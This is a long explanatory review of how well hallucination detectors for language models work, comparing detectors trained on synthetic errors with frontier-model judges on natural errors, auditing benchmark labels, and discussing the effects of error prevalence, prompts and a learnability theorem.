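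A probe outputs only a score, possibly one per token, whereas FaithLens also explains its verdict. A separate detector that checks answers against a document doesn't depend on the answering model's uncertainty. If a model always gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, its hidden state may contain no sign of uncertainty, but a detector can still compare the answer with a document that gives the correct year, 1889.

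## Tests on errors that models and people really make

Suppose a program makes false summaries by inserting the word "not" into true ones. "Customers accuse Apple of misleading them" becomes "Customers do not accuse Apple of misleading them." If the true summaries rarely contain "not", a detector can get nearly every training example right by flagging summaries that contain it, without using the article. It will also do well on test examples from the same program. But it will miss the error in a real model's summary that placed two critically ill boys in the US Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital elsewhere after a trip there.

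Any method of deliberately writing errors can leave marks like this, though most are subtler. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort test sets by the origin of their errors and warn that a score on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. They also describe "semi-natural" test sets, for which researchers provoke real mistakes, for example by withholding the document a model needs.

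Synthetic tests are a much poorer guide to how well a detector works than tests on natural errors, but synthetic training can still help a detector catch natural errors. MiniCheck's synthetic data raised its score on LLM-AggreFact, and Hallucination Self-Play improved on summaries and data-to-text after training only on question answering.

### Rule-made errors in summaries

Around 2020, researchers trained detectors on summaries corrupted by a rule-based program that inserted "not", repeated a word, or swapped a name, number or pronoun. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared this method with one that used the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, on the assumption that it would often contain a mistake. They also trained detectors on 2,000 human-labelled examples from XSum, a set of one-line BBC news summaries.

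The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50. The ranges cover different detector designs.

| Training errors | Held-out synthetic errors | Natural errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Natural errors, XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-made | Over 90 | 72–77 | 51–54 |
| Poor paraphrases | Over 90 | 64–72 | 52–54 |
| Human-labelled XSum errors | Not applicable | 56 at best | 66–79 |

On XSum, training on 40,000 or more synthetic examples produced an almost useless detector, while training on 2,000 human labels produced a useful one. The synthetic errors didn't resemble the summarization model's real errors. About 60% of its errors on XSum added information missing from the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors garbled an event while shortening or merging sentences, but the rules that generated synthetic errors imitated this almost entirely by swapping pronouns.

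But the detector trained on human labels from XSum did little better than chance on CNN/Daily Mail, even though all its training errors were natural. How closely the training errors match the errors in use seems to matter more than whether a person, a program or a model produced them.

Developers can't detect this problem from scores on synthetic examples. During training, the accuracy of Goyal and Durrett's detectors stayed constant on synthetic examples but fluctuated widely on natural ones. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an extreme case, an image classifier deliberately trained to be right on synthetic images and wrong on real ones. Tests on synthetic images alone could not reveal the fault. In ordinary training, the researchers found that error rates on synthetic and real images were somewhat predictive of each other.

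### TinyLettuce and its two versions

KRLabsOrg's *TinyLettuce* (2025) presents detectors small enough to run on an ordinary processor, the smallest with 17 million parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote 3,000 training examples from biomedical questions. Half of the examples contain an inserted error, typically a changed number, such as a maximum daily dose of ibuprofen. GPT-5-mini then wrote 600 test examples.

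| Detector or judge | Training data | F1, synthetic test | F1, RAGTruth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLettuce, 17M | Synthetic only | 90.9 | Not reported |
| TinyLettuce, 17M | RAGTruth's human labels plus synthetic | Not reported | 68.5 |
| LettuceDetect-base, 150M | RAGTruth's human labels | 87.6 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 83.7 | Not reported |

The scores of 90.9 and 68.5 come from different versions of the detector. The version that scored 68.5 was trained on RAGTruth's human labels, so the synthetic-only version would probably score lower on RAGTruth. Part of the gap comes from the test sets, since half the synthetic examples contain errors and only about 35% of RAGTruth's test responses do.

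LettuceDetect-base, an older detector from the same developers, also beats GPT-5-mini on the synthetic test, even though it never trained on synthetic errors. Beating GPT-5-mini on this test is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic training data helps. GPT-5-mini caught every error but raised many false alarms, so a different prompt might have closed much of the gap.

### Trained detectors lose most of their lead

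Two other studies compare a trained detector with a frontier judge on both kinds of error. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model separately on each of three datasets and tested it on held-out examples from the same dataset. One dataset, their own TRIVIA+, has natural errors, long source documents and up to six human labels per sentence. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert 11 kinds of error into correct text and trained detectors on about 90,000 examples. They tested them on similar errors that people had checked (HADTest) and on natural errors in summaries (FaithBench).

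| Test set | Errors | Trained detector | Frontier judge | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, question answering | Synthetic | Mistral-7B, 99.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 82.5 | F1 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | Natural | Mistral-7B, 67.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61.7 | F1 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | Mistral-7B, 66.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 69.4 | F1 |
| HADTest | Synthetic | HAD-14B-Binary, 87.8 | GPT-4o, 63.1 | Balanced accuracy |
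| FaithBench | Natural | HAD-14B-Binary, 57.7 | GPT-4o, 56.3 | Balanced accuracy |

The trained detectors lead by 17 and 25 points on synthetic errors. On natural errors, they range from 5 points ahead to 3 points behind. A paper that tests only on synthetic errors will therefore tend to exaggerate how well a small detector compares with a frontier judge.

The Mistral results arose because natural errors are harder to detect, not because transfer failed. The model was also trained on natural errors, which humans had labelled. When Chen and colleagues plotted the examples by how a language model represents them, HaluEval's errors formed a separate group from its correct answers, while natural errors were mixed in with correct ones.

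Some of the drop also comes from the different shares of hallucinated answers in the test sets. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, but the published scores imply that only about 18% of RAGTruth's are. If RAGTruth were balanced too, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give an F1 of about 78 instead of 67, which accounts for about a third of the 32-point gap.

The HAD comparison needs more caution. HADTest uses its creators' own definitions of the 11 error types, which appeared thousands of times in the detector's training but only in the prompt for GPT-4o. FaithBench is also unusually hard, because its creators chose summaries on which existing detectors disagreed. The trained detector's macro-F1 on FaithBench is 55.0, against 40.8 for GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o gave the same verdict on most summaries.

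On real ChatGPT responses from HaluEval, HAD's 14-billion-parameter detector was 79.9% accurate, close to GPT-4o's 81.3%. This result doesn't show whether the detector transfers well, because HaluEval's creators found hallucinations in only about a fifth of those responses, so a detector that never flagged anything would score about 80%.

Other kinds of detector show the same gap. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, found that probes trained on hand-edited errors did poorly on natural ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes a detector that measures how similar texts are in meaning, with its cutoff set to catch 95% of hallucinations. The detector raised no false alarms on a synthetic test, but on 300 RAGTruth responses it flagged 88% of the faithful ones.

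### Who writes the errors, and how varied they are

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough test of whether a detector learns one model's habits. The researchers took human-written reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite individual sentences to misstate the paper under review, following a detailed list of error types. They then trained another copy of Qwen3-32B to detect the changes. This detector has 32 billion parameters, several times more than most of the others covered so far.

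For the test, they had two other models insert the errors. The figures are F1 for whole reviews.

| Model that inserted the test errors | NeurIPS reviews | ICLR reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, as in training | 89.8 | 89.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.7 | 89.2 |

The detector evidently doesn't depend on Qwen's style. TinyLettuce supports this conclusion on a smaller scale, since one model wrote its training errors and another wrote its test errors.

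However, all three models followed the same instructions and put machine-written sentences into human-written reviews. A detector could do well in every row by identifying which sentences a machine wrote. Lin and colleagues discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning, and these would make a good control. They are machine-written but add no errors, so a detector that has learned to recognise errors should not flag them.

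The effect of variety in the training errors is harder to assess, because no study here varies it alone. HAD was trained on 11 types of error but still did poorly on FaithBench. Each of its training examples had at most one faulty passage, whereas real outputs often have several, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested how well models detect fabricated citations. The real fabrications they collected usually had several defects, such as a wrong title and a wrong venue, while those they made by altering a genuine citation rarely had more than one. The extra defects can make real fabrications easier to catch, so a test that uses single alterations could underestimate a detector.

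A possible compromise is to provoke natural mistakes by having a model answer without its source document. The model then makes its own errors, so nobody has to invent them. But Belikova and Rykov caution that such data contains too many of the errors that a missing document causes. Someone also still has to label the answers, because the model will sometimes be right anyway.

### Twenty real errors in 1,161 peer reviews

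Lin and colleagues also tested their detectors on mistakes that nobody had planted. Without seeing any detector's output, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers and found 20 (1.7%) that misstated the paper. The trained detectors had learned only from synthetic errors in ICLR reviews. The counts below are of whole reviews.

| Detector or judge | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Share of flags that are right |
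| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

The best trained detector finds every error, but its false positive rate is 22.1%. Of its 272 flags, 252 are false alarms, so only about 7% are correct. Training on synthetic errors helped both Qwen models, mainly by reducing false alarms.

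On synthetic NeurIPS reviews, the same detector caught 85% of the errors and flagged about 13% of the clean reviews, for an F1 of 86. Its F1 on the real reviews would have been about 90 if half of them had contained errors, so by that standard it transferred extremely well. Its actual F1 on the real reviews is 14, entirely because errors are so rare in them.

The result is based on only 20 errors. The detector found all 20, which is consistent with a true recall as low as 83%, and Claude found 17, so the detector's lead in recall could be luck. The difference in false alarms is too large to be luck, since the detector raised 252 and Claude raised 3. Claude is therefore far more useful to a conference organiser who wants to act on the flags. The detector might still save money as a first filter, because it would leave 272 reviews for Claude or a person to check instead of 1,161.

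The experts may have missed some errors, in which case some of the "false alarms" would be correct. A separate check suggests that few were. Lin and colleagues ran a detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%) of the 200 flags they inspected. In one confirmed case, the reviewer asked why the threshold was 0.5, when the paper gives 0.2. In another, the reviewer referred to the language model Phi-2 as Phi-3.

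Slips like these closely resemble the inserted errors, which may be why a detector trained on inserted errors worked so well here. But that detector picked out these examples, so they may not be typical of reviewers' mistakes. The reviewers were also people, and language models may make different errors. Some false alarms were understandable, as when a reviewer repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

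### Rare errors and false alarms

Precision depends on three numbers: the detector's recall r, its false positive rate f, and the share π of texts that contain an error.

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The first term in the denominator is the share of texts that the detector flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags by mistake. When errors are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more mistaken flags than correct ones, because nearly all texts are clean.

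*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports on a good detector, a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained on RAGTruth's human labels, which catches 78.5% of hallucinated responses and flags 10.0% of clean ones. The table shows what the detector's precision would be at different hallucination rates if those two figures stayed the same. The rates for Llama-2-7B and GPT-4 are for RAGTruth's question-answering task and come from *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

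| Source of the error rate | Share with errors | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, question answering | 51.2% | 89% |
| RAGTruth test set, all models and tasks | 34.9% | 81% |
| GPT-4, question answering | 4.4% | 27% |
| The peer reviews above | 1.7% | 12% |

So a detector's flags become less reliable as the model it checks gets better, even if the detector doesn't change. The true precision for GPT-4 could be even lower, because a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

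A measurement from another field supports the formula. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose flags were right 95.5% of the time, on average, in two collections where its targets were common. In a third, where targets made up 10.5% of the items, only 18.3% of its flags were right, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicted.

Frontier models used as judges can also raise many false alarms. GPT-5.1 wrongly flags 41% of valid citations, and Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of citations were fabricated, only 4% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 0.3% of the clean peer reviews but 15% of valid citations, so a low false positive rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

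The trained Qwen detector had a false positive rate of 22.1% on the peer reviews. For half of its flags to be right, that rate would have to fall to 1.8%, or at most 20 false alarms. A stricter cutoff might achieve this with lower recall, but choosing one requires natural errors with human labels, and the experts had to read about 58 reviews for each error they found.

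## Audits of the benchmarks and of the frontier judges

A small detector and a frontier judge may get the same score on natural errors because they are equally good, because wrong labels hide a difference, or because a poor prompt holds the judge back. Researchers have measured the effects of wrong labels and poor prompts, and both are larger than most of the leads that papers report.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels in LLM-AggreFact

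Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 claims from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from three others: HoVer, SciFact (scientific claims) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other structured data). Before the audit, they used a language model to check each claim without its document and remove those too vague to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed 42% of the claims. They used a program to remove another 3% that copied the document almost word for word, then balanced the numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

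The audit itself had three steps:

1. Four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B) judged every claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Language models checked whether the dissenting explanations were complete, logical and justified. Only 344 claims passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these claims and decided whether the model's explanation was correct and whether the claim was debatable. They went back over 171 cases in which their answers conflicted.

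The human label was wrong for 117 claims, or 6.7% of the total (the paper's introduction says 6.6%). Another 159 claims, or 9.1%, were ambiguous, and the models were wrong on the other 68. In one ambiguous case, the document was about Manchester United and the claim used the club's nickname, the Red Devils. Readers who know the nickname would accept the claim, but others might not.

Most of the corrections changed a claim's label from unsupported to supported. In the LLM-AggreFact part of the sample, unsupported claims fell from 547 to 414, while supported claims rose from 547 to 569, even though the researchers had removed ambiguous claims. The change was largest in AggreFact-CNN, where unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. Only 12 of that dataset's claims were ambiguous, so the document supported at least 14 of the 47 supposed hallucinations. Before the correction, a detector that rightly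 accepted those claims would have lost points for missing hallucinations.

Seo and colleagues warn that these rates don't apply to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced the claims first. The filter probably removed many ambiguous claims. Balancing probably raised the share of wrong labels, since it gave more weight to unsupported claims, where wrong labels seem to be more common. Nobody checked the 1,405 claims that didn't reach the third step, so the sample may contain more errors than the audit found.

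### How the rankings moved

The table gives macro-F1 before and after the cleaning for six of the nine ranked models. The two R1 models are open-weight and were trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. None of the general-purpose models had worked examples in their prompts.

| Model | Before | After | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 |
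| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 → 9 |

Every model's score rose, but the small detector MiniCheck gained 7.8 points while o1 gained 12.7. MiniCheck went from slightly ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind it.

The audit's method may explain part of this shift. The researchers could correct a label only if one of the four models had disagreed with it, so every correction moved the labels towards the verdicts of large general-purpose models. Any wrong label that all four models accepted remains. The researchers also saw a model's explanation when they judged each claim, and a fluent explanation can be persuasive. They left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 probably makes many of the same judgements as o3-mini and GPT-4o, which come from the same developer.

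The scores on the ambiguous claims show how strong this selection is. On these claims, o1 has a macro-F1 of 9.4 and MiniCheck has 30.9, when guessing would give about 50. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter the ambiguous set only if a model similar to o1 had already disagreed with its label. I still expect most of the corrections to be right, since two people had to agree on each one, but the size of MiniCheck's fall is less certain.

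### What wrong labels do to a score

A perfect detector disagrees with every wrong label, so if 6.7% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 93.3%. If it also matches the label on only half of the 9.1% of claims that are ambiguous, its score falls to about 89%.

Wrong labels also affect comparisons between detectors. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and a detector's own mistakes are independent of them, a true accuracy of a gives a measured accuracy of

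a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e at 6.7%, detectors that are really 90% and 87% accurate would score 84.6% and 82.0%. The gap shrinks from 3.0 points to 2.6, but the better detector still scores higher.

The ranking can change when a detector makes the same mistakes as the annotators. In the extreme case, a detector that reproduces every wrong label and is otherwise right would score 100%, which is 6.7 points above a perfect detector, even though its true accuracy is 93.3%. Real detectors are far from this extreme, but training on the same annotators' labels moves them toward it.

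FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is tiny by comparison. On roughly 1,260 claims, it amounts to about four verdicts. Si and colleagues used the cleaned labels, which is a strength of their study, but if just 1% of those labels were still wrong, about 13 claims would be mislabeled.

Differences in averaging also matter when the gaps between scores are this small. On the cleaned LLM-AggreFact, Yang and colleagues list 84.4 for their self-play detector and 86.4 for FaithLens. The first score is an average over eleven datasets, while the second also includes HoVer. On the same eleven datasets, FaithLens averages 86.8, so the gap is 2.4 points instead of 2.0.

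The choice of datasets has a larger effect. Neither of these comparisons includes CoverBench, where Seo and colleagues found that small detectors did worst. MiniCheck scored 59.3 there, ClearCheck 66.0, and o1 with worked examples 75.1. On LLM-AggreFact, the same three models scored within about four points of each other.

### The 900-answer study

A judge can also get a low score because it is prompted to check faithfulness to a reference answer when the annotators labelled factual correctness. For example, the reply "1889, as the entrance to the World's Fair" is factually correct but not faithful to the quiz dataset's reference answer, which is only "1889".

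Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 300 questions from three quiz datasets and had three small open-weight models answer each. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference answer wasn't enough. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271 (90.3%).

If both had assigned their labels at random, each at their usual rates, they would still have agreed on about 49.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

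κ = (0.903 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496) ≈ 0.81

The annotators therefore achieved about 81% of the possible improvement over chance, which is strong agreement for this kind of task.

Seven models then judged the answers under different prompts. One, the reference-support prompt, defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and barred the judge from using outside knowledge. Another, the factual-correctness prompt, had the judge assess whether the answer was factually correct, and didn't count a detail as a hallucination just because it was missing from the reference. The table totals the results for all 900 answers. The main annotator labelled 401 of them as hallucinated and 499 as clean. Each cell gives the result with the reference-support prompt, then with the factual-correctness prompt.

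| Judge | Accuracy | False alarms, of 499 | Misses, of 401 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% → 87.6% | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.2% → 86.3% | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% → 86.2% | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 75.3% → 82.8% | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.1% → 79.2% | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% → 75.9% | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
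| Llama-3-8B | 64.0% → 68.2% | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

GPT-5.4 went from last place to second when the definition in the prompt changed. A small detector with an accuracy of 75% would have scored 18 points higher than GPT-5.4 with one prompt and 11 points lower with the other.

The prompt told both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag unsupported claims. GPT-5.4 seems to have followed that instruction literally, while Claude Opus 4.7 let most of the true but unsupported claims pass. By the prompt's definition, GPT-5.4 may have been the more accurate of the two despite its 381 false alarms. Nobody can check this, because the annotators labelled the answers only for factual correctness.

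Two further tests suggest that the definition is responsible. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from the answers, the false alarm rate under the reference-support prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They also tested GPT-5-mini with a longer version of that prompt and a shorter version of the factual-correctness prompt, and found that the definition had a detectable effect but the length did not.

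With the better prompt, the best judges agree with a human annotator almost as well as a second human does. Claude Opus 4.7 has an average kappa of about 0.75, which is inside the 95% interval for agreement between the two annotators (0.73 to 0.88). But the judges' scores depend on one annotator's labels, and the answers were short and in English.

### Labels from automatic matching

In many studies of probes and uncertainty measures, a program labels the test answers instead of people. It marks an answer correct if it is similar enough to the reference. Valjakka and colleagues also tested this shortcut. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, agreed with the human label on 71% of the answers, even with a cutoff tuned on human labels. An 11-billion-parameter model, which checks whether the reference implies the answer, flagged 468 of the 499 clean answers.

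*HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same result for 500 human-labelled answers. Matching the text against the known answer gave the human label 69.4% of the time, while three language models that also saw the known answer gave it 89% to 90% of the time. A perfect detector would score only about 70% against labels made by text matching, so small differences between detectors' scores on such labels are very weak evidence of which detector is better.

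### Reasoning and worked examples

Letting a judge reason before its verdict can change its score substantially. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's average F1 on RAGTruth rises from 66.2 to 74.5 when it reasons first. Its precision rises from 53.6 to 68.3, while its recall falls from 90.9 to 83.1.

The gain is easiest to see in question answering, where the published scores imply that 160 of the 900 responses contain hallucinations. Without reasoning, GPT-4o detects 141 of them and wrongly flags about 290 clean responses. With reasoning, it detects 128 and wrongly flags about 120.

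Reasoning doesn't help every judge this much. DeepSeek-V3.2's average F1 rose by only 2.0 points, and its precision on question answering fell. Si and colleagues asked their judges to explain each claim before giving a verdict, and reported little or no effect on the verdicts. This may be because their test uses single claims, while a RAGTruth response has several sentences, and a judge that doesn't reason first can misjudge any of them.

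Worked examples help more consistently. Seo and colleagues wrote nine, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and used the same nine for every model. The examples raised o1's score on the cleaned data from 85.4 to 88.7, the highest in the study. They came from ANLI and synthetic data, not from the test datasets, and other sets of examples gave similar results. They therefore seem to clarify the task in general rather than teach the habits of one group of annotators.

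### Annotators' conventions

Every group of annotators has to settle borderline cases. If a response calls a restaurant with four and a half stars "popular", one group might accept this as a fair inference and another might mark it as unsupported. A detector trained on thousands of labels learns how its annotators usually decided such cases, but a judge with a short prompt has to guess.

The results on RAGTruth fit this explanation. On question answering, the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Yang and colleagues trained directly on human labels catches 119 of the 160 hallucinations, fewer than GPT-4o with reasoning. Its whole advantage comes from raising fewer false alarms, 37 against about 120 for GPT-4o.

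GPT-6 Sol, a much newer judge, has the same problem. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,675 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. The table compares GPT-6 Sol with the Llama-2-13B detector that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth's labels.

| Detector or judge | Hallucinated responses missed | Clean responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Pooled F1 |
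| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, one prompt | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7 | About 76 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on RAGTruth | 19.3% | About 13% | About 83.8 | 78.7 |

Llama-2-13B is a small model from 2023 and is very unlikely to understand text better than GPT-6 Sol. More likely, the annotators tolerated many things that GPT-6 Sol flags. The prompt may also have contributed to the result, since Liu and colleagues tried only one and asked for a verdict without an explanation.

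Another possibility is that GPT-6 Sol found real errors that the annotators had missed. The audit by Seo and colleagues gives this limited support. Of the 100 RAGTruth claims they examined, seven were ambiguous, and the final counts are consistent with no corrections. But a response contains many claims, so even a low error rate per claim could produce a fair number of mislabelled responses.

A detector that has learned one dataset's conventions should do unusually well on that dataset and less well elsewhere. Yang and colleagues used RAGTruth's labels to select the first training examples for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tested it on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact. The model scored 93.5 on the RAGTruth claims, ahead of GPT-5.2's 89.2, but averaged 81.4 on the other ten datasets, against GPT-5.2's 86.2. After two rounds of self-play on synthetic data, its RAGTruth score fell to 88.1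 and its average on the other ten rose to 84.0. It may have partly unlearned RAGTruth's conventions, but the test set has only 93 RAGTruth claims, so the drop is about five verdicts and could be chance.

Conventions matter even more when a detector has to mark the exact words that are wrong. Belikova and Rykov used a dataset in which about eleven people had marked each text, and compared each person's spans with those marked by a majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when they required identical spans, a rule that gives no credit to someone who finds the right error but marks one word too many.

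Real deployments have conventions too, so it might seem unfair to discount a trained detector's lead for this reason. A hospital may want a detector to flag any statement missing from the patient's record, even a true one, while a search company may not care. A detector trained on the hospital's own labels learns what the hospital wants, and any lead it has over a prompted judge is genuine.

This argument works for labels from the place where the detector will be used, but it is much weaker for a detector trained on RAGTruth's labels, because the hospital's conventions will differ. The hospital could also write its conventions into a frontier judge's prompt, which is far cheaper than labelling thousands of responses. In the 900-answer study, a new definition alone raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 29 points.

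Small models follow written conventions less reliably. All seven judges in that study applied the factual-correctness rule correctly to six simple test cases, but Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations in real answers. Detectors trained without human labels learn the conventions of whoever designed the synthetic data. They have no examples of the user's conventions and may not follow a description of them.

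### Which frontier models the comparisons cover

The studies that compare trained detectors with frontier judges mostly use judges from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. A few other studies include newer models.

| Study | Test | Newest judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | RAGTruth | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Si and colleagues | Cleaned LLM-AggreFact and HoVer | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Valjakka and colleagues | Short answers to quiz questions | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 |
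| Lin and colleagues | Peer reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | RAGTruth and five other datasets | GPT-6 Sol |

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2026) also tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but on synthetic errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 84% accurate at spotting altered facts in encyclopedia passages and quiz answers, while most of the others scored between 50% and 70%. The judges had no source document, so this was largely a test of factual knowledge. The best score for finding unfaithful steps in the records of AI agents was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese. Fine-tuning improved detection of particular kinds of error, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably to other data.

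No published study appears to give detection scores for the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-6 Sol is the closest model with published scores, but GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Release Date, Models, and Pricing* (2026). It is therefore unknown whether any small detector matches the best judges now available.

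GPT-5.2 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o as a judge on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, and a small further gain would put frontier judges ahead of FaithLens. Newer judges may gain less on RAGTruth, because even a more capable model can't apply the annotators' conventions without a description of them.

Cheap alternatives are also improving. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-6 Sol with decision models, which return a fixed verdict and a probability instead of writing text. One of them, Perplexity Decider, matched GPT-6 Sol's balanced accuracy on RAGTruth (82.7) and cost $0.09 for the whole test instead of $10.97. It missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses but flagged only 3.2% of the clean ones. If 4.4% of responses contained hallucinations, as with GPT-4's answers in RAGTruth, and both models' error rates stayed the same, about half of Perplexity Decider's flags would be right, compared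 with 13% of GPT-6 Sol's.

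## Mathematical results on learning without labelled errors

Experiments show how well particular detectors did, but not whether a better method is possible. Mathematical proofs can show that, though only for simplified versions of the problem. A 2025 theorem seems especially discouraging because, under its assumptions, a detector trained only on true statements usually can't work at all.

### The detection game

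*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a detector and an adversary. Both know a list of sets of statements, any of which could be the set of true statements. The adversary secretly picks one as the true set, K. It also picks G, the set of all statements that a language model might output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

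At each step the adversary reveals one statement from K, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every statement in K must eventually appear. The detector can check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any of the candidate sets, and then it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some step onward, even if it can't identify that step.

In the paper's example, the statements are whole numbers and the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. Suppose K is the set of even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd.

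A detector can succeed with this list of sets, although Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly write that none can. The smallest member of each set identifies it and must eventually appear in the stream, so a detector can guess that K is the set of multiples of the smallest number seen so far. At step t it checks the numbers from 1 to t and reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed set. The table shows this detector running on one possible stream.

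| Step | Number shown | Guess for K | Does a model with the multiples of 4 hallucinate? | Does a model with the multiples of 3 hallucinate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | Multiples of 6 | No | No (wrong) |
| 2 | 10 | Multiples of 6 | No | No (wrong) |
| 3 | 14 | Multiples of 6 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 18 | Multiples of 6 | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | Multiples of 2 | No | Yes |

From step 5 onwards, every verdict is right. The mistake is only in the example and doesn't affect the theorem.

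### Detection is as hard as identification

The theorem is that a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could identify K from the same stream. Identifying K means settling on the right candidate set after a finite number of steps.

The table illustrates half of the proof. Given a learner that identifies K, the detector treats the learner's current guess as the truth and checks G against it on a growing list of statements. Once the guess is right, the detector raises no more false alarms. If G contains a false statement, the list eventually includes it.

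The other half turns a successful detector into a learner. At step t, the learner takes the first t candidate sets and discards any that lack a statement shown so far. It then gives each remaining set to the detector as if it were a model's output, and picks the first one in which the detector finds no hallucinations.

Suppose K is again the even numbers. The learner rejects the multiples of 3 when 2 appears in the stream. The stream never rules out the set of all whole numbers, because that set contains every even number, but the detector eventually reports that a model with those outputs hallucinates. The even numbers pass both tests. Only finitely many sets come before K on the list, so the learner eventually rejects them all and settles on K.

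In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identification is possible exactly when every candidate set has a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that never all appear together in a smaller candidate set inside it. For example, the number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers. Karbasi and colleagues call their result largely negative because few collections of candidate sets meet this condition.

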